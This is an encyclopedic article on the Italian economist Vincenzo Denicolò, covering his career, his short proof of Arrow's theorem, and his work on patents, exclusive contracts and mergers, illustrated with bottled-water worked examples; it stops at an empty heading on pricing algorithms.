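# Vincenzo Denicolò: his career and his research on innovation, competition and pricing algorithms

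## Education, university posts and early work on social choice

Vincenzo Denicolò (born 1959) is an Italian economic theorist and professor of economics at the University of Bologna. He works mainly on innovation and competition policy and has published more than sixty refereed articles, according to his university staff page. Readers outside economics are likely to know only his work on pricing algorithms, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* and *Science* in 2020. With Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and Sergio Pastorello, he showed that simple learning algorithms can learn on their own to keep prices high. Lawyers also noticed the research, and the University of Oxford's law faculty has a blog post on it.

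### Competition between a few firms

Denicolò's main field is industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete in markets with few sellers and how policy should respond. Competition policy, called antitrust in the US, uses law and enforcement to restrain cartels, harmful mergers and abuses by dominant firms.

Suppose two firms sell identical bottled water that costs €1 a bottle to make. At a price of *p* euros, buyers want 13 − *p* thousand bottles a day. They all go to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices match. If both firms charge €7, they sell 6,000 bottles between them and earn €18,000 each, which is the best they can do as a pair. But a firm that cuts its price to €6.90 takes the whole market and earns almost €36,000. The other firm then has the same reason to cut, and so on down to €1. The cutting stops there because a firm that charges more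 loses all its customers, and a firm that charges less sells at a loss. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own.

Models in which rivals choose prices, as here, are called Bertrand competition. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything sells. In the Cournot equilibrium of the same water market, each firm makes 4,000 bottles, sells them at €5 and earns a profit of €16,000. With the same costs and customers, total profit is therefore either zero or nearly the monopoly profit, depending on whether firms are assumed to choose prices or quantities. One of Denicolò's first papers in the field, written with Flavio Delbono in 1990, compared research spending under the two assumptions.

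Both calculations assume that the firms compete only once. A firm that expects its rival to retaliate tomorrow may leave the price at €7 today, and the later work on algorithms is about this possibility.

### Degree, posts and advisory roles

Denicolò studied at Bologna, where he took a laurea (then the standard Italian university degree) in economics and commerce. Guido Candela supervised his dissertation, *Dynamic equilibria with exhaustible resources*. The earliest papers listed on his EconPapers page, from 1984, are on macroeconomics. They include an introduction to the Italian edition of essays by the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and a paper on what happens to capitalists when workers save.

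Sources differ on whether he also has a doctorate. The University of Bologna's *Curriculum Vitae*, his own CV from about 2017, lists only the laurea under "Education". *Vincenzo Denicolò*, a short biography from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank that names him as an academic affiliate, lists a PhD in economics from Bologna. The CV's account is more plausible. It comes from Denicolò himself and includes a dissertation title and a supervisor, which the biography lacks. It also fits the dates better, since Italy created its research doctorate only in 1980 and Denicolò already had a university post by 1983. The most likely explanation is that somebody changed "laurea" to "PhD" for American readers, though that is a guess.

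The dates below come from the CV. An open-ended entry means that the role was still running when he wrote it.

| Years | Role | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–88 | Assistant professor (*ricercatore*) | University of Bologna |
| 1988–90 | Associate professor | University of Bologna |
| 1990–93 | Professor | University of Parma |
| 1993– | Professor | University of Bologna |
| 1996–97 | Visiting fellow | University of Cambridge (Clare Hall) |
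| 1998, 2003 | Visiting professor | European University Institute |
| 1999–2002 | Director of the PhD programme in economics | University of Bologna |
| 2000–03 | Co-editor | *International Journal of Industrial Organization* |
| 2005–07 | Head of the Graduate School of Economics and Statistics | University of Bologna |
| 2006, 2007, 2009, 2010, 2015 | Visiting professor | University of Paris II |
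| 2008–10 | Director | Bologna Centre for Law and Economics |
| 2010 | Visiting scholar | University of California, Berkeley |
| 2010–16 | Professor | University of Leicester |
| 2012–15 | Research director, economics department | University of Leicester |
| 2014– | Member, Economic Advisory Group on Competition Policy | European Commission |
| 2015–16 | Panel member | *Economic Policy* |
| 2015– | Co-editor | *Journal of Economics and Management Strategy* |
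| 2016– | Member, Academic Panel | UK Competition and Markets Authority |

Denicolò's years at Leicester overlapped with his chair at Bologna. An old World Economic Forum author note, *Vincenzo Denicolò*, lists him as a professor at both universities and "currently on leave", but does not specify which one he was on leave from.

Both advisory roles have since ended, according to his current University of Bologna profile, which gives no end dates. The European Commission enforces competition law across the EU, and the Competition and Markets Authority is its counterpart in Britain, so for some years he advised two of the agencies whose decisions his research concerns. The profile still lists him as co-editor of the *Journal of Economics and Management Strategy* and head of the PhD programme in economics, which he was directing again by about 2017. The profile is undated, so the PhD post in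 particular may be out of date.

He is also a research fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), an independent non-profit network founded in 1983 that funds and circulates research and takes no policy positions of its own. CEPR's fellows and affiliates stay at their home universities, so Denicolò's employer remains Bologna. According to INOMICS, an economics careers site, CEPR has more than 1,300 fellows and affiliates, chosen by an appointments committee that its president chairs. A fellowship is therefore a mark of standing among European economists, and it connects fellows to the network. CEPR also runs a widely read series of discussion papers, where the pricing-algorithm study first appeared in 2018, two years before the journal version.

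According to the University of Bologna, he taught four courses in the 2025–26 academic year. In the autumn he taught an undergraduate course in industrial economics and a master's course in the theory and applications of industrial organization. From 10 February to 16 March 2026 he taught the economics of intellectual property to students on two master's degrees that combine law and economics. The university also lists master's dissertations he has supervised, including one on how patents shaped the worldwide Covid-19 vaccination campaign and one on a copyright dispute between Meta and the Italian collecting society SIAE. There is no sign that he changed posts later in 2026.

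### Arrow's theorem in four pages

Before patents and algorithms, Denicolò's subject was social choice, the theory of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective ranking. He published on it steadily from 1985 to 2000. The best way in is an old puzzle about majority voting, the Condorcet paradox. Three voters rank three options, best first:

- the first voter: *x*, *y*, *z*
- the second voter: *y*, *z*, *x*
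- the third voter: *z*, *x*, *y*

Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. The majority preference is therefore circular, and no option beats both of the others.

Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. Take any rule that turns individual rankings of at least three options into a social ranking. The social ranking must be complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if *x* is above *y* and *y* above *z*, then *x* is above *z*). Arrow then asked for four more things, which Yamamoto (2023), in *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem*, sets out in their modern form:

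- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Unanimity, or the weak Pareto condition: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank those two. If people change their minds about *z*, the order of *x* and *y* stays put.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always become society's.

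Each looks mild. The theorem is that no rule satisfies them all.

By the 1990s Arrow's theorem had many proofs, and teachers wanted shorter ones. Denicolò's *An Elementary Proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (1996) takes four pages in the *Japanese Economic Review*. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, lists it among the proofs written to spare students abstract deduction. The proof follows the classical plan. Cato (2013), in *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem*, groups it with proofs that first show how a group's power spreads from one pair of options to all pairs, and then how the powerful group can shrink. Hirokawa (2002), in *Arrowの一般不可能性定理についての簡略な証明*, explains that Denicolò added a preliminary step, which shows that if nobody is indifferent between two options, society cannot be indifferent either.

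**No ties.** Suppose society is indifferent between *x* and *y* although no individual is. Call the people who prefer *x* group *G*; everyone else prefers *y*. Place a third option *z* just above *y* in every person's ranking. By unanimity society ranks *z* above *y*, and since *y* ties with *x*, it also ranks *z* above *x*. If *z* is instead just below *y* in every ranking, the same reasoning puts *x* above *z*. But in both cases the members of *G* prefer *x* to *z* and everyone else prefers *z* to *x*, so the two social rankings contradict independence.

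Suppose group *G* gets its way on *x* over *y* even when everyone else wants the opposite. Let the members of *G* rank the options in the order *x*, *y*, *z*, and let everyone else put *y* first and order *x* and *z* however they like. Society puts *x* above *y* because *G* gets its way, and *y* above *z* by unanimity, so by transitivity it puts *x* above *z*. This holds however the outsiders rank *x* and *z*, so by independence *G* always gets its way on *x* over *z*. Repeating the argument with other options shows that *G* gets its way on every pair. Such a group is called decisive.

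**The group shrinks.** Suppose a decisive group of two or more people is split into two parts. The first part ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*, the second part ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and everyone outside the group ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. These are Condorcet's three rankings again. Both parts prefer *y* to *z*, so society does too. Nobody is indifferent, so by the first step society must rank either *x* above *z* or *z* above *x*. If it ranks *x* above *z*, it agrees with the first part against everyone else. If it ranks *z* above *x*, it must also rank *y* above *x*, which only the second part prefers. Either way, one part has prevailed on some pair when everyone else preferred the opposite, so by the spreading argument that part is decisive on its own.

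Unanimity makes the whole population decisive. Repeated splitting eventually reduces the decisive group to one person, who is a dictator. Reaching a single person requires a finite population, and Cato notes that with infinitely many people, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

D'Antoni illustrates how many rules the conditions exclude. With three voters, three options and no voter indifferent between any two options, there are more than 10^168 possible rules. Only eight satisfy independence and unanimity. Three are dictatorships, and the other five, including majority rule, each produce a circular ranking for some combination of the voters' rankings.

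In 2001 Denicolò published a two-page correction to the 1996 article in the same journal, and later authors, including Cato and Hirokawa, cite both. The error should not count heavily against him, because mistakes are common in this literature. Yamamoto recounts that Julian Blau found mistakes in Arrow's original argument, and that computer scientists who checked John Geanakoplos's popular short proofs found missing cases. Avoiding such gaps can make a proof much longer. Yamamoto's own fully formal derivation spells out every step, and it takes 2,313 lines to cover two people and three options.

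Denicolò's more original contribution to the subject may be a result from two years later. Denicolò (1998), in *Independent Decisiveness and the Arrow theorem*, showed that the theorem still holds if a strictly weaker condition, adapted from one of Amartya Sen's, replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives. This makes the impossibility result stronger, because it applies to more rules for combining individual preferences. Quesada (2002), in *More on independent decisiveness and Arrow's theorem*, argued that the proof contained an imprecision, but also showed that, given unanimity and an unrestricted domain, any condition that can replace independence in Arrow's theorem must imply Denicolò's, which is therefore the weakest that works.

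These papers have few citations. On EconPapers, whose counts are incomplete, six of the social choice articles, including the 1998 one, have between one and four citations each. A 2000 paper on bargaining theory and social welfare, written with Marco Mariotti, has 18. His 1993 article with Delbono on using a public firm to regulate innovation has 56.

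## Research on innovation and patents, 1988–2018

An invention can cost much more to develop than to copy. If anyone may copy it, competition pushes its price down to the cost of production, and the inventor never recovers the money spent on research. A patent prevents this by giving the inventor the exclusive right to make, use or sell the invention, usually for 20 years from the application. The drawback is a temporary monopoly. In the standard account of this trade-off, which Gallini (2002) traces to the economist William Nordhaus, patents encourage research and disclosure, but fewer people use the invention while the patent lasts.

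Suppose the bottled water in the earlier example is a new invention. Without a patent, it sells at cost, €1, and buyers take 12,000 bottles a day. They gain €72,000 a day, the difference between what the water is worth to them and what they pay, while the inventor earns nothing. With a patent, the price is €7 and sales fall to 6,000 bottles. The inventor earns €36,000 a day and the buyers' gain falls to €18,000. The remaining €18,000 is lost because the inventor no longer makes 6,000 bottles that people would have bought at cost. Protection must be sufficient for someone to invent the water, but any more than that makes this loss last longer than necessary.

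### Races between a few firms

Research spending also depends on how many rivals a firm has. Delbono and Denicolò (1988) studied this in *Incentives to Innovate in a Cournot Oligopoly* with a patent race, a model in which firms spend on research to be the first to make and patent an invention. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the article in 1991.

Each firm decides once how much to spend on research. Spending more improves its chance of innovating first, but the outcome also depends on luck. The winner patents a process that lowers its production costs, and then all the firms compete in quantities, as in a Cournot market.

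In most earlier models, the winner received a fixed prize. Extra rivals tend to make each firm spend more in that case, since a slow firm is more likely to lose. Delbono and Denicolò instead based the prize on the profits firms would earn in the market, which depend on the number of firms. For example, if the winner's cost of making a bottle of water falls from €1 to 50 cents and there are two firms, the winner earns about €18,800 a day and the loser €14,700, a gap of about €4,100. With five firms, the winner earns about €5,800 and each loser €3,700, a gap of only about €2,200.

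More rivals therefore make the race more urgent but the prize smaller. Delbono and Denicolò found that adding firms can raise or lower what each firm spends on research, and that firms may spend less than would be best for society. So there is no general rule about whether crowded or concentrated industries innovate more. Delbono and Lambertini later ran numerical simulations of a similar race in *Innovation and product market concentration* to see how an industry's research varies with concentration. Denicolò returned to the question in his 2018 work on mergers.

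The incentive to cut costs also depends on how firms compete. If the two water firms compete on price instead, the one with the 50-cent process can charge just under €1, take the whole market and earn almost €6,000 a day. The other earns nothing, so the gap between them is almost €6,000 instead of €4,100. This agrees with Delbono and Denicolò's 1990 paper. According to the economist Giacomo Bonanno, the paper found a stronger incentive to cut costs under Bertrand than under Cournot competition when the firms' products are identical. Bonanno adds that the ranking can reverse when the products differ a lot.

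With Piercarlo Zanchettin, then at the University of Leicester, Denicolò studied these questions in models of economic growth. In *Competition and Growth in Neo-Schumpeterian Models* (2004), they examined how competition affects growth when each invention builds on the last and leaves the previous inventor's firm outdated. Tougher competition cuts profit margins, which discourages research, but it can also move sales from outdated firms to the latest inventor, which encourages it. Three articles in the *Economic Journal* followed in 2010, 2012 and 2014, covering competition and growth, how industry leadership changes hands, and why firms in such models sometimes spend too much on research.

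### Long patents or broad ones

A government can reward an inventor by making a patent last longer or by making it broader, so that it gives more protection while it lasts. Meller (2023), in *Incentives in R&D markets*, warns that economists measure breadth in several ways, for example by the highest price the owner may charge or by what it costs a rival to imitate the product. A short, broad patent and a long, narrow one can be worth the same to the inventor, so the policy question is which does less damage.

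By the mid-1990s, theorists disagreed about how long and how broad patents should be. Richard Gilbert and Carl Shapiro had found in 1990 that patents should be narrow and last forever, while Nancy Gallini had argued in 1992 for broad patents of limited length. In *Patent Races and Optimal Patent Breadth and Length* (1996), Denicolò extended the analysis to many firms racing for the patent and offered an explanation for the disagreement: the less efficient competition is in the product market, the more likely broad, short patents are to be best.

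The water example in the table shows why. It compares three patents that earn the inventor the same total profit, ignoring interest. The broad patent lets the inventor charge the full monopoly price. One narrow patent caps the price at €4. The other narrow patent lets in a single rival, whose imitation costs €4 a bottle to make, and the two firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

| Patent | Owner's profit per day | Loss to society per day | Years needed | Total loss |
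|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | €36,000 | €18,000 | 15 | €99 million |
| Narrow, with a price cap | €27,000 | €4,500 | 20 | €33 million |
| Narrow, with a costly imitator | €25,000 | €18,500 | 21.6 | €146 million |

The price cap cuts profit by a quarter and the loss to society by three-quarters, so the long, narrow patent is clearly better. The imitator, by contrast, lowers the price by only €1, to €6, and makes 2,000 bottles a day at four times the necessary cost. Society then loses slightly more each day than under full monopoly, and the losses last longer.

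According to Meller, Denicolò's conditions concern how society's welfare during the patent falls, and how the incentive to innovate rises, as breadth increases. If both curves are concave, and at least one strictly so, each increase in breadth does more harm and adds less incentive than the one before, so the patent should be narrow and last for ever. If both are convex, the opposite holds, and the patent should be as broad as possible. Many cases fit neither condition. In 2001, Tuomas Takalo found a more general test, which compares how strongly length and breadth each affect an invention's value to its owner and to society.

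The result that patents should last for ever comes from models that treat an invention as a single event. These models leave out the damage a patent does when others need to build on the invention, so the result should not be taken literally as policy advice.

### Paying inventors to disclose

In the research described so far, a patent is a reward for research. Courts also justify patents as a deal in which the inventor publishes how the invention works and receives a temporary monopoly in return. In *The contract theory of patents* (2003), Denicolò and Franzoni worked out what this second justification implies on its own by assuming that inventions arrive by luck and so need no reward. The inventor in their model chooses between a patent and secrecy.

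Three hypothetical inventors can each patent an invention for 15 years or keep it secret. Rivals would work out Anna's invention within two years, so she patents it and gains 13 more years of monopoly than secrecy would have given her. Bruno could keep his secret for 50 years, so he doesn't patent. Carla expects to earn about the same either way. If she patents, society gains the knowledge without any more monopoly than it would have had under secrecy. A longer patent would persuade more inventors like Carla to disclose, but it would also prolong Anna's unnecessary monopoly. Because the law cannot set a different term for each invention, the best length is a compromise between these two effects.

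Denicolò and Franzoni found that the best patent length is greater than zero even when the patent does nothing to encourage research, and that it is shorter for bigger inventions. Where competition in the product market is intense, society gains less from disclosure, and patents should cover a smaller share of inventions.

A firm that keeps an invention secret risks that someone else will invent the same thing and patent it. Some legal systems let the first firm keep using the invention under a first-inventor defence. Denicolò and Franzoni (2004), in *Patents, Secrets, and the First-Inventor Defense*, argued against this defence. They held that if patents have the right length, the second inventor should be able to stop a first inventor who chose secrecy from using the invention. This gives inventors a reason to disclose.

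Secrecy also leads rivals to spend money rediscovering what somebody already knows. In *Innovation, Duplication, and the Contract Theory of Patents* (2008), Denicolò and Franzoni concluded that when this happens, patents reward inventors at a lower social cost than secrecy does. Secrecy could do better than patents if inventors licensed their secrets to would-be copiers and kept the money saved by avoiding duplication. But they cite evidence suggesting that such licensing is limited, which they say only "hints at" the superiority of patents.

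Later evidence supports the value of disclosure. When the US Congress considered publishing patent applications sooner, 26 Nobel laureates objected that this would stifle invention. According to a CEPR column, patenting, research spending and innovation rose after the change. This is evidence for early publication within a patent system, but it does not settle whether patents are better than secrecy.

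### Do patents pay inventors too much?

In *Do patents over-compensate innovators?*, Denicolò (2007) asked whether existing patent protection is too strong. The answer depends on how much inventions increase with research spending. High rewards are worth their cost if extra spending produces many more inventions, but not if good ideas are scarce.

Denicolò and Zanchettin (2022), in *Patent Protection for Complex Technologies*, give a compact version of the condition. In it, μ is the inventor's reward as a share of what a permanent and perfectly enforced patent would earn. The elasticity of the supply of inventions, ε, is the percentage rise in the chance of success when research spending rises by 1%. In the simplest case, buyers gain nothing until the patent expires, so society's benefit is proportional to the chance that the invention happens multiplied by 1 − μ, the share left after the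 inventor's reward.

Now raise μ by 1%. The share left for society falls by μ/(1 − μ) percent. Research spending rises by 1%, because firms keep entering the race until the expected profit is gone. The chance of success therefore rises by ε percent, which makes research more attractive and raises spending by a further ε percent, and so on. Altogether the chance of success rises by ε/(1 − ε) percent. At the best level of protection the loss and the gain are equal:

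μ/(1 − μ) = ε/(1 − ε), so μ = ε.

The inventor's share should equal the elasticity. At an interest rate *r*, a patent that lasts *T* years gives the inventor a share of 1 − e^(−*rT*). If the interest rate is 5%, the patent should last about 7 years for an elasticity of 0.3 and about 14 years for an elasticity of 0.5.

In his 2007 paper, Denicolò takes the elasticity from empirical studies of research spending and inventions, which he interprets as putting it at 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5, the simple formula would make today's 20-year patents too generous, since they give the inventor 63% of the full value. But buyers usually gain something even at monopoly prices, which increases the value of having the invention. With the figures from the water example, this raises the best patent length to about 22 years. Real patents also give less protection than their 20-year term suggests, because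 courts strike some down and drug companies spend much of the term on testing. Denicolò (2021), in *Patents and the Covid-19 vaccines*, puts the average effective life of a drug patent at around 12 years, which gives the inventor 45% of the full value.

These calculations show only how finely balanced the question is. Denicolò's own assessment also drew on estimates of the private and social returns to research. He concluded that, on the available evidence, patents "do not overcompensate innovators", although a more precise assessment would need more research.

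In later work, Denicolò and Zanchettin identified a further effect that favours stronger patent protection, this time for technologies that combine several inventions. If a product needs two inventions and is worthless without both, a better reward raises the chance of each, and the chance of getting both rises by more than either. With an elasticity of one half for each invention, the best patent length doubles from 14 to 28 years when the first invention is useful only as a step towards the second. Many economists think protection should be weaker for such technologies because patent holders get in each other's way. Denicolò and Zanchettin left these coordination problems out of their model and did not compare the sizes of the two effects, so they offer the result as a reason for caution, not as a proposal for longer patents. An earlier version, *Some Simple Economics of Patent Protection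 for Complex Technologies*, came out as a CEPR discussion paper in 2018.

Other economists think patents do more harm than good, and some would abolish them. Bertolotti (2022) found some evidence for their side in a change to US law that lengthened patent terms by different amounts in different technical fields. Research and innovation fell when the change was announced and stayed lower after the longer terms took effect. Bertolotti thinks the drop lasted because inventors had published less in the meantime, leaving others less to learn from. An essay from Brookings, a US think tank, links strong protection to less new and follow-on innovation. It also reports that lawsuits by "patent trolls" cost the US economy an estimated $500 billion between 1990 and 2010, but it describes abolition as too radical.

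The two sides are partly measuring different things. The elasticity of 0.5 describes how inventions respond to research spending, not whether patents cause that spending. Denicolò's model assumes that they do, because an inventor without a patent earns nothing in it, whereas Bertolotti's results suggest that longer patents do not always bring more research. Denicolò himself points out in the vaccine article that imitation takes time, which gives the first firm a head start even without a patent. If patents barely affect research, then even a modest reward is too much. The 2007 conclusion is therefore reasonable for industries such as pharmaceuticals, where copying is easy and research is expensive, but much less secure for the patent system as a whole.

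### Covid-19 vaccines and a "utopian" reform

Denicolò set out his policy views most openly in a 2021 article on vaccines in the *UniCamillus Global Health Journal*. When India and South Africa wanted to suspend intellectual property rights on Covid-19 vaccines and drugs, he argued that patents had done little harm in rich countries. Moderna's vaccine, at close to €25 a dose, sold for perhaps ten times its production cost, whereas Gilead's hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir had launched at more than 500 times its cost. Italy would spend less than €2 billion on about 100 million doses, roughly the economic cost of one week of mild lockdown. He attributed the shortages of early 2021 to the time manufacturers needed to expand production rather than to patents, since a company that has set its price has no reason to turn buyers away.

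Denicolò favoured compulsory licensing of vaccines for poor countries such as Uganda, which spent about $50 per person a year on health and where only 1% of people had been vaccinated. Under compulsory licensing, a government lets local firms make a patented product in return for a modest royalty. Prices would fall where people could not afford the vaccines, and companies could still recover their research costs in rich countries. He opposed a general patent waiver. Companies will not invest in the next vaccine, he wrote, if they expect to lose the patent once the vaccine exists, although cancelling it always looks efficient at that point.

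Denicolò then noted in the article that, of the four main vaccines used in the West, only Janssen's came entirely from a large drug company; the others began in universities or their spin-offs. He therefore sketched a system without drug patents, in which universities and public laboratories would design the drugs, the state would run the clinical trials, and private companies would only manufacture the drugs, at prices close to cost. He conceded that "perhaps the suggested reform is utopian."

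This is consistent with the 2007 paper, which was about how much to reward private inventors, because the reform would stop relying on them. But public researchers would need some other reason to turn basic science into usable drugs. Denicolò called this probably the most critical part of the plan but did not analyse it.

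## Exclusive contracts, mergers and the move to pricing algorithms, 2007–2020

A patent lets its owner shut out rivals by law. A firm can also try to shut them out with an exclusive contract, under which a buyer agrees not to buy from the firm's rivals. Antitrust courts must decide whether such a contract excludes competitors or is just a way of competing for the customer. US courts judge each contract on its effects, under the rule of reason, as Grigolon and Sovinsky (2026) explain in a study of the chipmaker Intel.

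Denicolò had written on antitrust before he turned to exclusive contracts in earnest. RePEc's list of his publications includes a 2007 article on predation and a 2008 article, with three co-authors, on when patent holders that make no products should be able to get injunctions. Soon afterwards he began his main work on exclusive contracts with Giacomo Calzolari, a colleague at Bologna.

### Why would a buyer sign?

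In the 1970s Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others associated with the University of Chicago argued that a firm should not be able to profit from using exclusive contracts to shut out rivals. In the bottled-water market described earlier, a monopoly costs buyers €54,000 a day. A firm that wants buyers to stop dealing with its rivals must compensate them for that loss, but it would earn only €36,000 a day as a monopolist. On this view, exclusive contracts that buyers sign must have some other benefit, such as protecting a supplier's investment in its retailers.

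Later theorists found exceptions, but most depend on someone being absent when the parties sign, such as a rival that has not yet entered the market. Calzolari and Denicolò wanted a theory for the many antitrust cases in which the rival has been selling for years and could have offered exclusive contracts of its own.

In their model, a seller that knows exactly what a buyer will pay has no use for exclusivity. It does best by letting the buyer have both brands, which maximizes the total gain, and taking its share through a fixed fee. But sellers usually can't tell buyers with high demand from those with low demand, so they have to make the deal meant for small buyers unattractive enough that large buyers won't take it. Without exclusivity, a seller can do this only by cutting the quantity of its own product. An exclusivity clause cuts the rival's quantity instead, which also puts off large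 buyers if they are the ones who most value having both brands.

### Equal rivals: the 2013 paper

Calzolari and Denicolò applied this idea to identical firms in *Competition with exclusive contracts and market-share discounts*, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2013 and won a best paper award from the Association of Competition Economics. In the model, buyers know their own demand but sellers do not observe it. Each firm would gain by offering exclusive contracts if its rival did not, but both lose when both offer them.

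The reason is that exclusivity changes what the firms compete for. Normally they compete for each extra bottle, and a firm can keep its price above cost because some customers prefer its brand. With exclusive contracts, they compete for all of a buyer's purchases at once. The buyer takes whichever offer is worth more overall, so brand differences no longer allow a firm to keep its price above cost.

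For example, a supermarket chain can stock one or both of two brands of water, each costing €1 a bottle to make. If it stocks only one, its demand is the same as in the earlier water market. If it stocks both, its gross profit in thousands of euros a day is 13(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − ½(*q*₁² + *q*₂²) − ½*q*₁*q*₂, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are thousands of bottles. To keep the arithmetic short, each firm charges a single price per bottle, which is simpler than the pricing in the paper.

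| Exclusive contracts | Price of each brand | Each firm's daily profit | Chain's daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | €5.00 | €21,300 | €42,700 |
| Allowed, exclusive price of €2.86 | €4.20 | €18,800 | €51,400 |
| Allowed, exclusive price of €1 | €2.60 | €11,100 | €72,000 |

In the last two rows the chain still buys both brands, but only because their ordinary prices leave it as well off as the exclusive offer would. The firms would like to keep the exclusive price high, but above €2.86 either one would earn more by undercutting the other and winning all of the chain's business. So even when they coordinate as well as they can, the firms earn less than under a ban.

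Calzolari and Denicolò found that between equal firms, market-share discounts are worse than exclusive contracts, even though the buyer only has to give the seller a certain share of its purchases. If the chain loses 50 cents in discounts on brand A for every extra bottle of brand B it buys, a bottle that B sells for €5 really costs it €5.50. If B offers similar discounts, A's bottles become more expensive too. Each bottle then carries both firms' margins, an effect economists call double marginalization, so prices rise and buyers are worse off.

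An authority that allowed the discounts and banned outright exclusivity could therefore be banning the less harmful practice, at least where the firms are evenly matched, which is rare in the cases that reach court.

### A dominant firm: the 2015 paper

Calzolari and Denicolò (2015), in *Exclusive contracts and market dominance*, studied a dominant firm, one with lower costs or a better product than its rivals. They again assumed that sellers are unsure about demand. Their main result is that the dominant firm can impose exclusivity without paying for it if its advantage is large enough.

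Suppose the leading brand still costs €1 a bottle to make, but the other brand comes from many small producers who make it for €8 a bottle and sell it at that price.

| | Exclusivity banned | Exclusivity allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading brand's price | €5.75 | €7.00 |
| Leading brand's daily sales | 6,300 bottles | 6,000 bottles |
| Small producers' daily sales | 1,800 bottles | none |
| Leading firm's daily profit | €30,100 | €36,000 |
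| Chain's daily gain | €27,500 | €18,000 |

The chain loses €9,500 and the leading firm gains only €5,900, so by the Chicago argument they should never sign the contract. But once exclusivity is legal, the leading firm stops offering water at €5.75 without the clause, so the chain can't choose the left-hand column. It gains €18,000 if it signs and €12,500 if it buys only from the small producers, so it signs without any payment from the leading firm.

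In the full model, buyers differ in size. In the 2013 draft of the paper, buyers with low demand accept exclusivity. Those with the highest demand still buy both brands, because there are no larger buyers whom the seller needs to deter by making this contract less attractive. They pay an extra fixed fee, which Calzolari and Denicolò compare to a "tax" on variety. The rivals therefore lose sales but stay in business, unlike in theories where exclusion works by driving rivals out or keeping them too small to be efficient.

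When the advantage is small and the dominant firm faces a single strong rival, exclusive contracts lower prices, as in the 2013 result. When the advantage is intermediate, some buyers can gain while others lose.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that buyers have no bargaining power. A large chain might threaten to stock only the rival's water for a while unless the old terms came back, but the theory excludes such threats. The assumption is more plausible for thousands of small shops than for the big computer makers in the Intel case, which Calzolari and Denicolò discussed in a 2016 column, *Needed: A theory of harm for the Intel case*. The model also covers only a single period, whereas Grigolon and Sovinsky, who study Intel's alleged agreements between 2002 and 2009, stress effects that build up over time. A chipmaker that loses sales today may be less able to support and upgrade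 its products later, which makes them less attractive even to computer makers that never signed such an agreement.

### The demand-boost theory

Calzolari, Denicolò and Piercarlo Zanchettin (2020) then argued in *The demand-boost theory of exclusive dealing* that little of this depended on uncertain demand. Exclusivity brings a firm extra sales, which are worth having only if the price of the last unit is above its cost. It can be above cost for any reason, such as sellers' uncertainty about demand, retailers' dislike of the risk of a large fixed fee, or firms' charging by the bottle, as in the examples here. The gain must also outweigh any price cut needed to win the buyer's agreement. If the small producers' cost were €2 instead of €8, the leading firm would have to sell exclusively at just under €2, and would earn €11,000 a day instead of the €14,100 it could make without exclusivity.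 In this example, exclusivity becomes more profitable than selling without it when the small producers' cost passes about €2.40.

Competition authorities therefore need to measure the size of the dominant firm's advantage. Calzolari and Denicolò (2014), in conference slides that share the 2013 paper's title, suggested inferring it from market shares. This is practical but imperfect, because exclusive contracts themselves raise the dominant firm's share. They also suggested that the "as-efficient competitor" approach, which tests whether a rival with the same costs could match the dominant firm's offer, "may be fundamentally flawed". In their theory, the harm is greatest when the rival is much less efficient, a case the test does not consider. Other economists defend comparing prices with costs because an incumbent competing with a rival for buyers must give up some profit to win exclusivity.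 The disagreement is about whether the rival can make a serious offer for all of the buyer's business.

In *Exploiting rivals' strengths*, a 2020 discussion paper, Calzolari and Denicolò showed that a dominant firm can profit more from such contracts by letting buyers purchase the rival product and taking a cut than by shutting rivals out. At best, it earns as much as if it had removed the competition and acquired the rivals' technology for free. In the water market, with a rival cost of €5, it would then earn about €37,300 a day, compared with €36,000 for a monopolist that has only its own brand.

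### Do mergers cut research?

In 2017 the European Commission approved the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, on condition that DuPont sold much of its pesticide business, including most of its pesticide research organisation. The Commission feared, among other things, that the merged company would develop fewer new products.

The argument is that a merger can discourage innovation because a new product takes some of its sales from rivals. Suppose a new pesticide would cost Dow €80 million to develop and earn it €100 million, of which €40 million would come out of DuPont's profits. As a separate company, Dow would develop it. After a merger, the €40 million would come out of the merged company's own profits, so the pesticide would add only €60 million, less than its development cost, and the company would drop it.

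Denicolò and Michele Polo replied in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, published as a discussion paper in 2017 and in *Economics Letters* in 2018. They pointed out that two firms may spend money looking for the same thing, and that a merger can end the duplication. Suppose each firm spends €10 million on a project with a 40% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent. There is then a 64% chance that at least one succeeds and a 16% chance that both do. A merged firm could put the €20 million into one laboratory. If that doubles the chance of success to 80%, the merger makes the invention more likely.

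If the extra money raises the chance only to 55%, the merged firm should keep both laboratories, and the duplication argument no longer applies. The result therefore depends on how quickly the returns to research fall as one laboratory spends more. If they fall quickly, the merged firm keeps both projects but has less reason to spend on either, as the Commission feared. Concentrating the research in one laboratory can be better when returns fall slowly. No general theory can settle this for every industry, which is consistent with Denicolò's finding thirty years earlier that adding firms to a patent race can raise or lower each firm's research.

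However, more innovation would not make such a merger good for customers. In the 16% of cases where both laboratories succeed, separate firms would sell competing products and buyers would pay less, so the duplication has some benefit for customers even though it is wasteful for the firms.

Denicolò and Polo followed this with a broader assessment, *The innovation theory of harm: an appraisal*, in 2018.

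### From contracts to algorithms

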